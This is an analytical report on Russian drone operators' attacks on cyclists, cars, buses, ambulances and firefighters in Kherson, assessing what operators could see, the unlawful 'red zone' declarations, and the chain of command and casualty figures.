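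People who argue for meaningful human control often list information, time and the ability to abort among its conditions. The operator who attacked Pavlenko appears to have had all three. The evidence for information is a little weaker than the evidence for time and the ability to abort, which comes from the length of the pursuit and the working video link, because most of the pursuit is missing from the footage and the camera angle was poor. Still, the operator saw clearly enough to follow one cyclist and drop a munition within a couple of metres of her, and could have looked for longer before deciding. The operator in the vegetable seller's case probably had even better information.

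This conclusion covers only what was available to these operators, not whether they were free to use it. Drone video does not show what a commander told the operator that morning, or whether someone else was watching the same screen and chose the target. The operator may have had orders to attack anyone who moved on that road, as the "red zone" posts threatened, and so might never have asked who Pavlenko was.

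The footage is also a poor record of what the operator believed, so the false caption matters. It was posted on the day of the attack with a three-second clip of a computer screen showing a still image from the drone. It says that "Ukrainian Armed Forces soldiers ride bicycles", that this one had been "accurately eliminated" and that medical evacuation was not allowed to approach. The Commission describes what is almost certainly the same attack, on an unnamed 23-year-old woman cycling from Antonivka to Kherson that September. According to the Commission, the post also said that the victim was "for now" severely injured, and it ended the remark about medical evacuation with a smiley face.

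The caption might reflect an honest belief that she was a soldier. There was a military checkpoint in the underpass, and an operator who knew about it could have taken a cyclist heading that way for a soldier returning to her post. The checkpoint also seems hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that it identified no military personnel at the times and places of the attacks it investigated, unless the Commission did not count a position some 50 metres away. But the operator began following Pavlenko roughly 350 metres from the underpass, on a main road that civilians used to get into the city. The caption also does not mention the checkpoint. Its only argument is that soldiers ride bicycles, which would make every cyclist in Kherson a suspect and falls far short of what the law requires.

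In a commentary on its investigation, Human Rights Watch (2025) called the caption a lie. It was certainly false, but it was a lie only if its writer knew this. The wording gives some support to that view, since someone injured "for now" has not been eliminated, and the longer video, which a channel posted on 9 October, shows Pavlenko riding on after the explosion. The channel's followers could not see this from the still image. The writer may have wanted to make an attack on a civilian look lawful, as the channels that accused the vegetable seller apparently did two years later. Given the smiley face, the line about bicycles could also be a joke for followers who did not believe it and were not expected to.

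The words about medical evacuation are the most interesting evidence of orders, because they read like a rule that somebody had laid down. Attacking the medics would have been unlawful even if Pavlenko had been a soldier. However, one sentence by an unknown author is weak evidence that any commander gave such an order, and the author may not have been the operator or even have spoken to them. To settle what the operator believed, an investigator would need the operator's testimony or the messages between the drone crew and whoever wrote the caption.

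## Attacks on cars and buses in declared "red zones"

The caption about Anastasia Pavlenko gave a reason for attacking her, that soldiers ride bicycles, but the Telegram channels often gave no such reason for attacking cars. From June 2024 the channels posted maps of Kherson with Antonivka and the Dniprovskyi district coloured red, and announced that any vehicle moving there was a target.

### What the channels announced

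Human Rights Watch reviewed more than 40 posts with the same text, which begins "Any movement of motor vehicles will be considered a legitimate target." The writers also declare critical infrastructure a target and tell civilians to limit their movements and leave the area if possible. One appeared in December 2024 on a channel whose owners describe it as the official channel of the Dnepr Group of Forces, the Russian command responsible for the Kherson area.

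According to the Commission, some posts included a map with about 45.5 square kilometres marked in red. The writers who posted one such map on 6 October 2024 promised that their teams would destroy any transport in the red zone and called this one of their primary objectives. The Commission found that the attacks extended beyond the area marked in red.

The zone also grew. The Commission reported in October 2025 that a channel had posted a map in May that divided the city into sectors, with a team for each, and that another post in June had announced that the strike zone would expand. By late August, drone operators were attacking civilian cars on the M-14 highway between Kherson and Mykolaiv, according to Life in War's *They wanted us to break down and beg to surrender Kherson* (2025). Traffic resumed after the authorities and the army put up nets along the road and deployed electronic jamming.

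The channels published different versions of the rule. The standard text covers motor vehicles, but a post of 30 July 2024 made "any movement" a target, which would include pedestrians. In practice, a parked car could be a target too. On 2 August, Serhii Dobrovolskiy, the commercial director of a window company, had just parked outside his apartment building when an operator dropped a munition on one of the cars there. A fragment pierced his heart. We therefore can't assume that the posts are the exact instructions operators followed, or that a commander wrote them. But people close to the units published the rule for months, and many of the attacks fit it.

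### Why the declaration has no legal effect

Civilians do not lose their protection because of where they are, and driving to work through a declared "red zone" is not taking part in the fighting. Human Rights Watch concludes that an attacking force cannot designate "civilian free zones", and that people who stay after a warning keep their full protection. Otherwise an army could empty a city by threatening to attack everyone who remained.

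The laws of war require an attacker to give civilians effective advance warning of attacks that may affect them, if circumstances permit. Whether a warning is effective depends on its timing, whether it reaches the people concerned and whether they can get away. For example, an army about to bomb an ammunition store, which is a military target, might warn people living on the street so that they can avoid becoming incidental victims. The red-zone posts instead presented civilians' own cars as the target. Human Rights Watch considers the posts unlawful as warnings because they falsely imply that an attacker may legitimately target civilians.

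The warnings were also poor practical advice. They gave no time for a particular attack and no date when the danger would end. Residents trying to leave as advised had to travel through the zone, where they became targets under the same post if they went by car. Many could not realistically walk out. The head of the Dniprovskyi District Council estimated in November 2024 that between 65 and 80 per cent of those still living in the two districts were older people.

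A car's location can still be evidence of who is inside. If all the residents had left and only soldiers used a certain road, an operator could reasonably take that into account. But Antonivka still had residents and, until December 2024, a working cancer hospital that patients and staff reached by car.

### Petro's van and the silver SUV

Petro, 67, and his wife Tetiana owned a grocery shop in Antonivka. Every morning he drove her as far as the Salut shopping centre in their white Mercedes Sprinter van, and she walked the rest of the way because he did not want to risk a drone attack by driving further. He usually picked her up at the shopping centre too, but on 26 August 2024 he decided to collect her closer to the shop. At around 6 p.m. Tetiana phoned their daughter Nataliia, who heard "Hello" and then an explosion.

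Human Rights Watch verified the drone's video of the attack. It starts with the drone flying over houses, about 100 metres behind the van. The operator catches up with the van and follows it for 500 metres. As the van enters the roundabout near Salut, a munition hits the roof above the driver's seat. The van continues for a few metres and crashes. Petro died in hospital of a head injury, and Tetiana had a broken arm.

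A channel posted the video at 8:44 that evening. About half an hour later, Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians attack civilian car in Kherson, killing a man* (2024) reported the regional administration's announcement that a drone had hit a married couple's car. This was probably the same attack, although the administration gave the man's age as 68 and the location as the neighbouring Dniprovskyi district.

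If Petro was driving between 40 and 80 km/h, the operator followed him for roughly 22 to 45 seconds. That is long enough to study a vehicle, but from above and behind the operator may have seen little more than a white van. Human Rights Watch's description of the video mentions no weapon, uniform or military marking, and nothing that would have identified the driver as a grocer. A shopkeeper might well own such a van, though a soldier could have borrowed it. The operator may therefore not have known who was inside, but had no visible reason to think the van was being used by the army.

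A week later, on 2 September, a channel posted a video of an attack on a silver SUV in Antonivka. The operator tracks the car as it turns onto Molodizhna Street and follows it for about 200 metres, which would have taken 9 to 18 seconds at the same speeds. The munition hits the left side of the windscreen and the car stops. Human Rights Watch used the shadows to estimate the time as about 1 p.m. Local media and officials reported that a drone attack at about that time killed a recently retired doctor from Kherson's cancer hospital and injured his wife as they were driving home.

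The SUV is very probably also the car in paragraph 30 of the Commission's May 2025 paper, where a woman from Kherson describes driving through Antonivka with her 60-year-old husband in September 2024 when a drone hit their vehicle. He died and she lost an eye. The Commission illustrates her account with stills from a video posted on 2 September. The date of the post, the place and what happened to the couple all match. Neither report links the two accounts, and the Commission does not mention the car's colour or the husband's profession, so the match is not certain. Anyone adding up cases from both reports should probably count the two accounts as one case.

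The caption with the SUV video was "Any movement in the red zone is a trigger for a strike. Any." It also advised drivers to assume that their vehicle was a potential target. Human Rights Watch's footnote for these words cites a post from 12 August. Unless the footnote is wrong, the caption predates the attack by three weeks, so it can't reflect anything the operator noticed about this car.

### When the operator could see more

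The Commission found that in some attacks operators waited to release the explosive until a car had stopped and the passengers were opening the doors, which it thought probably made the blast more lethal. The wait also gave operators a view of the people getting out, which could have helped them identify who was in the car, but they attacked at that moment. A 63-year-old man from Antonivka was injured while stepping out of a car in August 2024. A channel posted the video with the usual statement that any transport in the red zone was a legitimate target.

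Some vehicles had markings that showed who was using them. On 14 August 2024 a channel posted a video of a munition hitting a white water truck with a car parked beside it. Both belonged to International Blue Crescent, a Turkish aid organisation that was bringing water to residents near Antonivka. The attack killed two of its volunteers. The vehicles had large "IBC" stickers, which Human Rights Watch could see in the drone footage.

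In other cases the channels described civilian cars as if they were military. On 31 October 2024 an operator flew a one-way attack drone about 1.2 kilometres along the main road in Antonivka and into the back of a car. The driver, Vitaliy, was on his way to the hospital where his mother was having chemotherapy. He survived with concussion and walked on to see her. The caption described the video as footage of "equipment being destroyed". It added that any vehicle in the area was a target, so the writer could apply that label without knowing anything about Vitaliy.

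According to Life in War, the channels regularly claim that the operators attack only soldiers and Ukrainian army transport. They also alleged that soldiers were at the cancer hospital, which its director, Iryna Sokur, denies. On the morning of 26 November 2024, a nurse there, Tetiana Starostenko, saw a drone chasing a car towards the hospital at high speed. The explosive hit the back of the car and killed a laboratory technician in the front seat.

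### Buses and taxis

An operator who watches a bus for a while can see people getting on and off. The Commission interviewed a 61-year-old woman from the village of Poniativka who heard drones overhead while waiting at a bus stop in September 2024. As she was stepping into a minibus, an explosive fell nearby and left her with two fractures. *Civilian killed in Russian attack on shuttle bus in Antonivka, Kherson Oblast* (Mazurenko, 2024) cites the regional governor's announcement that a munition dropped on a shuttle bus in Antonivka on 2 October fatally injured a 69-year-old woman. Kherson prosecutors said that another attack, on 1 December, killed three people and injured eight.

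City officials counted 22 buses damaged by drones between May and mid-December 2024. Human Rights Watch analysed five videos of attacks on buses but could not determine who was inside. An army can use a bus to move troops, so the vehicle alone doesn't show whether the passengers were civilians. In the captions the Commission quotes, however, the writers do not allege that soldiers were on board. In October 2024, one mocked "another smart guy" for trying to slip past the "hunters" on a bus. Sokur told Life in War that public transport in the Antonivka district stopped completely after 2 December.

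The channels singled out taxi drivers for threats. One channel posted a video of an attack on a car on 30 August 2024 and wrote that another "taxi driver" would not be finishing any more rides. The channel may have used the quotation marks to suggest that the driver really worked for the army. A post on 4 October threatened to kill all taxi drivers. The same day, the head of Kherson's military administration reported that a drone attack had injured a taxi driver the day before. Human Rights Watch found a video of an attack on what appears to be the driver's car.

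Viktoria Fomina, a 47-year-old taxi driver, was on her way to a home in Antonivka on 18 August when an explosion damaged her car's wheels. She jumped out, and within minutes she heard another drone and ran, just before a second explosive hit the car's roof. An operator might say that they could not see the driver during the first attack, but before the second, Fomina had been standing next to the stopped car.

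### Vehicles that nobody could identify

Human Rights Watch researchers could not tell who was using most of the vehicles in the 42 Telegram videos. The organization cites press reports of volunteers refitting ordinary Fords and Toyotas for the Ukrainian army, which helps to explain the difficulty. The researchers matched three of the videos with local reports, which indicated that the people attacked lived or worked in Kherson. The silver SUV and the taxi attacked on 3 October appear to be among the three. From the footage alone, the researchers might not have been able to tell who was using the SUV.

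Local officials and journalists announce when a drone kills a retired doctor, but presumably not usually when it destroys a car full of soldiers. The method was therefore much more likely to find civilian victims than military ones, so its results do not show that the other 39 vehicles were probably civilian too.

The two videos that Human Rights Watch left out of its count are less clear than they sound. In the one with the assault rifle, two men, one of them in camouflage trousers, get out of the car only after a munition explodes near it. The rifle is good evidence that the men were soldiers, but it comes into view only after the attack. Unless the operator had information from before the clip, they attacked the car without knowing who was in it.

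In the other video, the man in body armour is approaching a civilian vehicle when a drone drops a munition on him. He runs and takes the armour off while the drone follows. The armour is beige, and Human Rights Watch notes elsewhere that volunteers and emergency workers near the front also often wear that colour. One of the people killed at the water truck seems to have been wearing body armour. Leaving both cases out was cautious, and it means the count may be too low as well as too high.

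The Commission sounds more confident about similar footage, calling the targets visibly civilian. The two inquiries may partly have been answering different questions. A car can be visibly civilian because it is an ordinary model with no military markings, but Human Rights Watch wanted to know who was using it. The Commission knew this when it had interviewed the passengers, but for a car known only from a video, Human Rights Watch's caution seems better justified.

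### Two ways to decide about the same car

Suppose an operator sees an unmarked car driving through Antonivka. The camera is above and behind it, and the people inside are not visible.

Under the law of war, an operator who is in doubt about a car must treat it as civilian. The operator therefore needs a positive reason to think that the car is a military target, such as soldiers getting into it or reliable information about that particular vehicle. Without such a reason, the operator can keep watching or ask someone who knows more, but must not attack if the doubt remains. Even if the car is a military target, the operator has to consider whether the attack would cause excessive harm to civilians nearby.

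Under the red-zone rule, the operator needs to know only that the car is moving and that it is inside the zone. The two procedures give different answers as the operator learns more:

| What the operator learns | Under the law of war | Under the red-zone rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about who is in the car | Keep checking or let it go | Attack |
| It has just picked up two people with shopping | Let it go | Attack |
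| It is carrying armed soldiers, with no civilians nearby | May attack | Attack |

The answer in the right-hand column stays the same whatever the operator learns about the passengers. The operator still has to find the car, decide whether it is inside the zone and release the munition, and can break the rule by mistake, for example by hitting a car just outside the boundary. But even if a human confirmed every strike carefully and honestly, the criterion would still be unlawful, because that person would be checking only whether the target fits the rule they were given or adopted. A sharper camera and more time to look would only help an operator who accepted the red-zone rule apply it more accurately.

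A Russian commander could correctly object that the legal procedure lets some soldiers escape. Soldiers in an ordinary car may be bringing ammunition to a position that fires across the river, and an operator who follows them to find out more uses up battery and may lose the signal. The commander could add that drivers in Antonivka often acted suspiciously, speeding and changing direction when a drone came near.

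Civilians sped and swerved because of the drones. Vadym Lytvynenko, a businessman, drove his mother to and from work every day at 80 to 100 km/h because he thought speed was his only protection. Viktor Kolisnyk, a gynaecologist at a Kherson hospital, sped up and swerved for several minutes with his wife beside him before an explosion injured his leg. When operators attack every moving car, everyone has a reason to drive in a way that looks suspicious. The law also accepts that some soldiers will escape. Human Rights Watch recommends that Ukraine distinguish the civilian vehicles its army uses in populated areas from other cars. This would make it easier to check whether a car is a lawful target, but it would make no difference to an operator who attacked any car that moved.

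An operator who follows the red-zone rule will sometimes hit a lawful target because the army uses the same roads. The man with the rifle may be an example. Finding a soldier or a grocer in a destroyed car therefore doesn't show that the operator knew who was inside. A better test would be whether the same operator had ever followed a car through the red zone and let it go because it was unclear who was in it.

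## Repeated attacks on ambulances, rescuers and burning homes

Russian drone operators attacked ambulances and fire engines, often where a drone had already injured someone or started a fire. An operator who attacks an unmarked car can say they did not know who was inside, but this is harder to say about an ambulance, because health services mark ambulances so that people can recognise them.

### Special protection

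The law of war protects civilian medics from attack, as it does all civilians. It also gives medical staff and vehicles what lawyers call special or specific protection, which obliges both sides to "respect and protect" them. *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House (Gillard, 2026), says that respecting them rules out directing attacks at them, and protecting them means taking feasible steps to help them work. Military ambulances have this protection as well as civilian ones. The red cross emblem makes it easier to see who is protected, but does not itself confer the protection.

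An ambulance can lose its special protection if somebody uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, such as moving ammunition or able-bodied soldiers, but not for taking a wounded soldier to hospital. Even after a harmful act, the protection ends only when the enemy has given a specific warning and nobody has acted on it. Gillard found no reports of such warnings before attacks on medical facilities in Ukraine. An ambulance that loses special protection still has the ordinary protection of a civilian object, so an attacker may target it only if its use has turned it into a military objective. An attack on a lawful target nearby can damage even a specially protected ambulance without being illegal, if the attacker has taken precautions and the expected harm is not excessive.

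Wounded people also have special protection, including wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting. The Commission says fire brigades do too, citing the article of Additional Protocol I on civil defence. Ordinary houses and neighbours who help put out fires have no special protection, but the basic ban on attacking civilians and their property covers both.

### 27 August 2024

At about 5 p.m. on 27 August 2024, ambulance driver Viacheslav Khlopov was taking a doctor and a medical assistant to two people a drone had injured in Antonivka. As he approached the roundabout near the Salut shopping centre, where an operator had attacked Petro's van the evening before, he saw a drone start to follow the ambulance.

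Human Rights Watch verified the drone's video, which a Telegram channel posted the next day. It begins with the drone following the ambulance. The ambulance slows down, a munition lands in front of it, and three people run into a nearby building. All three crew members had concussion. The explosion wrecked the ambulance's tyres, fuel tank and underside, so the police had to take the crew and their patients to hospital.

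The attack took place 300 metres north of the roundabout. At the speeds assumed for Petro's van, the operator had been following for 14 to 27 seconds, or a little longer because the ambulance slowed down. Human Rights Watch lists this among attacks on marked ambulances, though it does not say how clearly the markings show in the footage. In daylight and from behind, the operator had a good chance of seeing them. The operator released the munition as the ambulance was slowing down, and would have seen who got out by waiting a few more seconds.

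Photographs taken afterwards show three people in civilian clothes and beige body armour changing the ambulance's tyres. The same colour made Human Rights Watch unsure whether the man in another video was a soldier.

### The night of 28 October 2024

Two months later, at about 8 p.m., another crew drove to the riverbank in Antonivka, where a munition from a drone had injured two people in the legs. The driver, Volodymyr Pavlyuk, used a flashlight to guide Dr Serhiy Kuchirenko and the medical assistant, Viktoria Zhogha, to the patients, who were lying about three metres from the ambulance. He then went to the back of the vehicle for the stretcher. Zhogha and Kuchirenko were beside its open right-hand door when she heard a drone and shouted a warning. It was too dark for her to find anywhere to hide, and a munition exploded as she tried to climb into the ambulance.

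Pavlyuk put his colleagues and the two patients into the ambulance and drove off on a punctured wheel. He stopped under a tree to wait for a second crew. Kuchirenko, 64, died of his injuries. Zhogha had fragment wounds in her legs, hip and stomach. Pavlyuk said he had seen no Ukrainian soldiers close by and heard no outgoing fire.

The next day, a channel posted a video of the attack with two clips from a thermal camera. In the first, a drone hovers above a tree near some houses and drops a munition. A dog runs away, and a person's silhouette is visible on the ground. Human Rights Watch thinks this is probably the attack that injured the two patients. In the second clip, a drone flies to the same place and hovers over the ambulance. At least five people are moving nearby, three of them where the survivors said the crew had been standing. A munition falls towards them and explodes near the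 front right side of the ambulance.

Thermal video makes people and warm engines easy to find at night, but it does not show colours. Painted stripes, lettering or a red cross can disappear if they are the same temperature as the bodywork around them. Human Rights Watch knew from the survivors that the vehicle was an ambulance, but someone who had only the thermal picture might have seen a van with people around it. The Commission argues that operators attacked in daylight and could see their targets well. That is convincing for most of the attacks, but it can't settle whether this operator recognised the ambulance.

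The operator may have seen more than the published clip shows. Some DJI drones have an ordinary camera as well as a thermal one, and the ordinary camera might have picked up headlights or Pavlyuk's flashlight. But Human Rights Watch doesn't say which model this was.

The earlier attack is the better evidence that the operator recognised an ambulance. A drone had just injured people at this spot, and an operator who knew that and saw a vehicle stop beside them could easily infer that it was an ambulance without reading its markings. The drone in the second clip flew to the same location, and by the next day somebody had combined the two recordings. This suggests that the people flying the drones knew at the time that the attacks were connected, although whoever edited the video could have made the connection afterwards. We also don't know whether one operator carried out both attacks or how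 much time passed between them. It was probably at least several minutes, since somebody had to call the ambulance and the crew had to drive there.

Mistaking the wounded for soldiers would be a weak defence for an operator, because wounded soldiers and military medics also have special protection. An operator would have a better defence if they thought ordinary soldiers had come in a van to fetch their comrades, since those soldiers would not have that protection. But nothing in Human Rights Watch's description of the footage suggests that soldiers were present, and an operator in doubt had to treat the people on the screen as civilians.

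The published video has a derogatory phrase about Ukrainians on the screen, but this doesn't show what the operator recognised before releasing the munition.

### "Priority target"

The Commission quotes a text that channels often published with videos of attacks on rescuers. Its writer warns emergency services responding to attacks that they are certain to become a "priority target". The Commission doesn't say when this text first appeared, so we can't assume that the operator on 28 October had read it or had similar orders.

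The text does not meet the legal requirements for a warning. A warning that ends an ambulance's protection must identify a harmful act so that someone can investigate and stop it. The writer objects only to rescuers dealing with the results of attacks, which is their job.

The text also differs from the red-zone rule because an operator who prioritises emergency services as targets has to recognise them first. A clear marking on the roof would make that operator's attack easier.

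### Other rescuers

Human Rights Watch documented five attacks on marked ambulances between August and October 2024. In three of them, the crew was responding to a call from people injured in an earlier drone attack. In a fourth, on 21 October, the crew had come for a stroke patient, and a munition injured three medics as they walked towards the building. The first three cases don't by themselves show that operators waited for ambulances. UN monitors attributed 70 per cent of the civilian casualties they recorded in Kherson in January 2025 to drones, so ambulance crews there would often have been on their way to drone victims anyway.

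Some of the Commission's cases involved repeated attacks. A 50-year-old woman from the village of Veletenske was bleeding heavily after shelling in October 2024. The first ambulance could not help her because a drone had hit it. When a second came, a drone dropped one explosive near her and another on the front of the ambulance, which caught fire. She saw a nurse escape, but the driver burned inside. In November, a drone injured a man on his moped in the village of Stanislav. While an ambulance crew was giving him first aid, two explosives fell on their ambulance.

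Drones also destroyed two ambulances parked at Antonivka's cancer hospital that month. By then the hospital had set up an emergency operating room on its first floor for patients injured on their way in. In both videos of attacks on its generators, the drone hovers for several seconds before dropping a munition, so the operators had at least a short time to look.

Drones also attacked firefighters. A rescue worker named Mykola told Human Rights Watch that his team was putting out a house fire on the outskirts of Kherson in April 2024 when a drone came across the river. Everyone hid in the burning house. The drone circled the yard, apparently while its operator looked for people, and then munitions set the team's vehicle on fire. The vehicle was black but had the emergency service's logo on it.

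One video posted in October 2024 combines 16 clips of a building in Antonivka. Drones drop munitions on it in 12 separate attacks. One clip shows the building on fire, the next shows a fire engine in the street, and the last shows a munition falling on the fire engine in front of the burning building. Satellite images date the damage to between 26 June and 9 July. Even if the operators first saw something military in the building, that would not explain the attack on the fire engine.

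### The house in Antonivka and the fire at Dobra Nadiia

Valeriy Sukhenko, a mechanic, and his wife Anastasia Rusol lived in a single-storey house in Antonivka. At about 4 p.m. on 17 November 2024, he heard a drone overhead and ran inside. Within seconds, a one-way attack drone hit the roof. The roof collapsed and a fire started.

About ten minutes later, Sukhenko and a neighbour were still trying to put the fire out when another explosion knocked him unconscious for a few seconds. When he came to, he saw a second drone inside the house. The attack left a bone in his leg exposed and severely damaged the couple's hearing. A metal fragment killed the puppy that Rusol was holding inside her coat. Nobody could telephone from the house, so a neighbour ran to a church that had a connection and called the police. The police took an hour to fetch the couple, using an armoured vehicle because a drone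 might have attacked an ambulance. Neighbours told the couple that another drone dropped a munition on the house that night and destroyed it.

Human Rights Watch mentions no drone footage of this case, so what the operators saw is uncertain. The first operator probably saw Sukhenko go indoors. The second could see a burning house and perhaps the two men fighting the fire. The couple said there were no military positions next to their home. Even an operator who thought soldiers were using the house would have needed a reason to attack it again while it burned.

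The Commission found the same general sequence in many places, often with more drones staying overhead while people tried to put out the fire. On 8 July 2025, a drone set fire to a house in Dobra Nadiia, a village in neighbouring Dnipropetrovsk Province, while the owner was on her way to work and her 60-year-old mother was in the garden. The owner hurried back, and she and her neighbours tried to put out the fire, but they had to stop when another drone arrived.

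She does not mention a second explosion. The second drone may have been there only to film, as in some of the videos the Commission reviewed. The people on the ground could not tell, and they had good reason to expect an attack. An operator could therefore stop the firefighting without dropping a munition, and a count of munitions dropped would not include such a case.

### What happened to rescue work

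The head of an ambulance service in Kherson Province told the Commission that drones had hit most of its ambulances and artillery had hit others. In July 2025, one repaired ambulance was back at work for only 12 days before a drone damaged it again.

Crews that still had vehicles often could not use them in time. The head of the Dniprovskyi District Council said that drones sometimes delayed help for hours. Mykola's service asked the army whether drones were in the area before sending a team, but he said that even after the all-clear, one could appear within five minutes of the team's arrival. A man from Antonivka who was injured at home walked for about two hours, covered in blood, to a place where an ambulance could collect him. The ambulance for the man from Poniativka who bled to death beside his wife came too late because of the danger from drones. Such delays and the loss of other services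 were among the reasons people moved away.

The attacks have continued. A drone injured an ambulance driver and a paramedic in Kherson on 16 November 2025, according to the city's military administration (Balachuk, 2025, *Russians attack ambulance in Kherson*). Журавльов reported another attack in September 2026 that injured three medics in the city's Korabelnyi district. Outside Kherson, ABC News' *Russia targets emergency crews at the site of a deadly strike* (2026) describes an 8 November drone strike on rescuers in Komyshuvakha, in the Zaporizhzhia region. They were working at a former school that Russian guided bombs had hit six days earlier.

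### More decisions and more time

Many attacks on pedestrians and cars involved one pursuit and one operator confirmation. The repeated attacks involved a second confirmed attack on the same place, about ten minutes after the first at the house in Antonivka and probably several minutes after it at the riverbank. By then the screen also showed something new, such as a fire or people coming to help. Anyone who had made the first attack by mistake had a chance to notice the mistake before the second.

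Different operators may have made the first and second decisions. If so, nobody reconsidered their own decision, but a second person looked at the scene afresh, which is roughly the purpose of a second check. That second look would have helped if the first operator had missed something that the second was likely to notice and care about. If both had the same orders, or the same view of who counted as a target, the second would probably make the same decision.

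The extra time could also put more people in danger. An ambulance needs several minutes to reach a wounded person, so an operator who came back later, whether to reconsider or to attack again, found more people there.

The record again mostly leaves out any operators who returned, recognised an ambulance and flew away. Mykola estimated that drones followed his service's vehicles on about half of their deployments, but the service counted only five damaged vehicles in Kherson between May and December 2024, so most of those flights presumably did not end in a hit. Some operators may have held back, and others may have missed, lost the signal or had no munition left.

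## The command above the operators and who has been held responsible

If the two operators who attacked Valeriy Sukhenko's house had the same orders, someone above them must have given those orders. No investigator has published any such orders, but investigators know who was in a position to give them. In October 2025 the Commission reported that it had identified several drone units, some of their operators and the commanders of the military units they belonged to. It named two generals but not the operators.

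### From the operator to the General Staff

The operators work in drone units on the left bank, in the occupied parts of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia provinces. The Commission found that these drone units are affiliated with various army units, all part of the Dnepr Group of Forces. Colonel-General Mikhail Teplinsky commanded the group at the time of the report. He reported directly to General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff and commander of all Russian troops in Ukraine.

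Euromaidan Press' *UN traces Kherson's "human safari" up the chain of command* (2025), based partly on an interview with the Commission's chair, Erik Møse, extends the chain to President Putin. This matches the formal hierarchy, since Putin is the supreme commander-in-chief. But the Commission's account of the drone units stops at Gerasimov, and the article names Sergei Shoigu as defence minister, a post he had left in 2024. The chain of command also shows only who could have known about the attacks, and we need other evidence to find out who did.

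A Ukrainian criminal case offers rare evidence of how a drone unit's commander worked. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *Following SSU investigation, traitor sentenced to life imprisonment for guiding russian drones*, a schoolteacher sent the coordinates of Ukrainian troops in Kherson to a contact in Russian military intelligence who commanded the drone operators of a reconnaissance battalion in the Dnepr group. The security service is not a neutral source, but if its account is right, at least one commander in the group personally collected targets for his operators and was able to find lawful ones.

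Some of the launch sites also suggest that superiors were involved. Witnesses and officials in Dnipropetrovsk Province told the Commission that drones came from the direction of the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, or from close to it, and a drone crew is unlikely to set up beside a nuclear plant without permission.

Volodymyr Saldo, the Russian-installed governor, helped the units from outside the military chain of command, and his help gave him no authority over their operators. In September 2024 he posted that he had handed over drones to soldiers on the left bank. In 2025 he posted recruitment advertisements for one drone unit and wrote that drones from a factory he had visited were "working en masse" in the Dnepr group's area.

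### How far the attacks spread

The Commission's case against the command depends heavily on the scale of the campaign. Its May 2025 paper described attacks along 100 kilometres of riverbank, and its October report extended this to 300, partly because the investigation had progressed. The October report includes a drone attack in Dnipropetrovsk Province in August 2024, and one in November 2024 on people collecting humanitarian aid in Solonchaky, a village in Mykolaiv Province. The campaign had therefore reached both provinces well before the Commission first reported on it. The campaign was probably also growing, since residents told the Commission that drones were increasingly hitting places further from the river.

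Several authorities have counted the people killed and injured by drones:

| Period | Area | Killed | Injured | Who counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2022 to April 2025 | Kherson region | 179 | 1,481 | UN monitors |
| June 2024 to 10 March 2025 | Two districts of Kherson Province | 146 | 1,405 | Ukraine's Prosecutor General |
| July 2024 to October 2025 | Kherson, Mykolaiv and Dnipropetrovsk provinces | Over 200 | Over 2,000 | Local authorities |

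We can't add the rows together because their periods overlap, and we can't subtract them because the authorities must have counted differently. The last row covers seven more months and a much larger area than the one above it but includes only about 55 more deaths, even though the Commission found that the attacks intensified in 2025. The UN monitors' figures are a more reliable measure of how concentrated the harm was in one region. Ukrinform reports that Kherson region accounted for 62 per cent of the casualties the monitors attributed to Russian short-range drones in Ukrainian-held territory.

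*Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026) gives the most recent figures from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine. Short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 across the country that month, well below the July peak. In Kherson region, all weapons together killed 6 civilians and injured 105, fewer than in previous months. The monitors suggest that the truce around Oleshky may partly explain the fall in Kherson, but it covered only the last five days of October. From January to October, civilian casualties from all weapons in Ukraine were 63 per cent higher than in the same period of 2025.

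In September 2026, local officials said Russian attacks were killing or injuring around 20 people a day, according to ABC News' report from Kherson, *'The basement saved me'* (2026). The UN total for the region in October averages fewer than four a day. UN monitors publish only what they can verify, and September may have been worse, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

At the end of October, *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine's Kherson Oblast* (Mukhina, 2026) reported the regional governor's figure of up to 6,500 drone strikes a week. This is a maximum count of strikes, and it presumably includes strikes on soldiers and strikes that hit nobody. Most of the strikes can't have injured a civilian, since the region had 111 verified casualties in a month. The figure is therefore useful for judging how many drones the Russian forces had,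 but not how many civilians they attacked.

People also left Antonivka, whose population fell from 4,570 in May 2024 to about 2,300 that December. By October 2025, local authorities had told the Commission that some areas were almost empty and that drones and other weapons had damaged or destroyed nearly 3,000 homes in the three provinces. Most of those who stayed were older, could not move easily, could not afford to leave, or were looking after relatives or property. Mukhina puts the number who remain at 140,000, which probably covers the whole Ukrainian-held part of Kherson Province.

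### From a pattern to a policy

The finding of crimes against humanity depends on an organisational policy behind the attacks. Under the *Elements of Crimes*, which the International Criminal Court (ICC) uses to interpret its statute, the state or organisation must actively promote or encourage the attack. In exceptional cases, a deliberate failure to act can be enough if its aim is to encourage the attack, but a court may not infer a policy solely because nobody intervened. No Russian commander is known to have ordered a stop to attacks on civilians in Kherson, and Russia is not known to have investigated any operator, but these facts alone would not prove a policy.

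The Commission therefore based its argument on the units' conduct. The attacks formed a pattern because they were frequent, went on for over a year and covered a long stretch of the river. Drone units spread over a wide area along the left bank used the same methods, and the Commission concluded that they were acting under an organisational policy. It cited their common command as further support.

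Crews could also have come to use the same methods without instruction. The channels were publishing videos of the attacks, and a crew far upriver could have watched and copied them. Similar drones and terrain would also lead to similar tactics. But copying doesn't explain why the commanders let the attacks continue. Their units needed a steady supply of drones and munitions, and somebody kept issuing them while the videos appeared on Telegram.

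Other evidence suggests planning. The channel that posted a map of the city's sectors in May 2025 announced that each sector now had "specific tasks and designated teams". An enthusiastic supporter could have invented this, but if it is true, someone with authority over several teams had divided the city among them. The writer also promised that the teams would dismantle the city brick by brick "thanks to the successful 404 command leadership".

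The Commission explains in a footnote that "404" is a derogatory Russian term for Ukraine, so the writer might have been sarcastically thanking Ukraine's commanders. Or the writer may have been praising the commanders of Russia's 404th Motorised Rifle Regiment. Ukrainian prosecutors have since accused ten of the regiment's drone operators of attacking civilians in Kherson throughout 2025. Neither the Commission nor the prosecutors connect the post to the regiment, and the number alone doesn't prove a connection. If the post does refer to the regiment, it links the plan for the city to a particular headquarters, and investigators should be able to find out who was in charge there.

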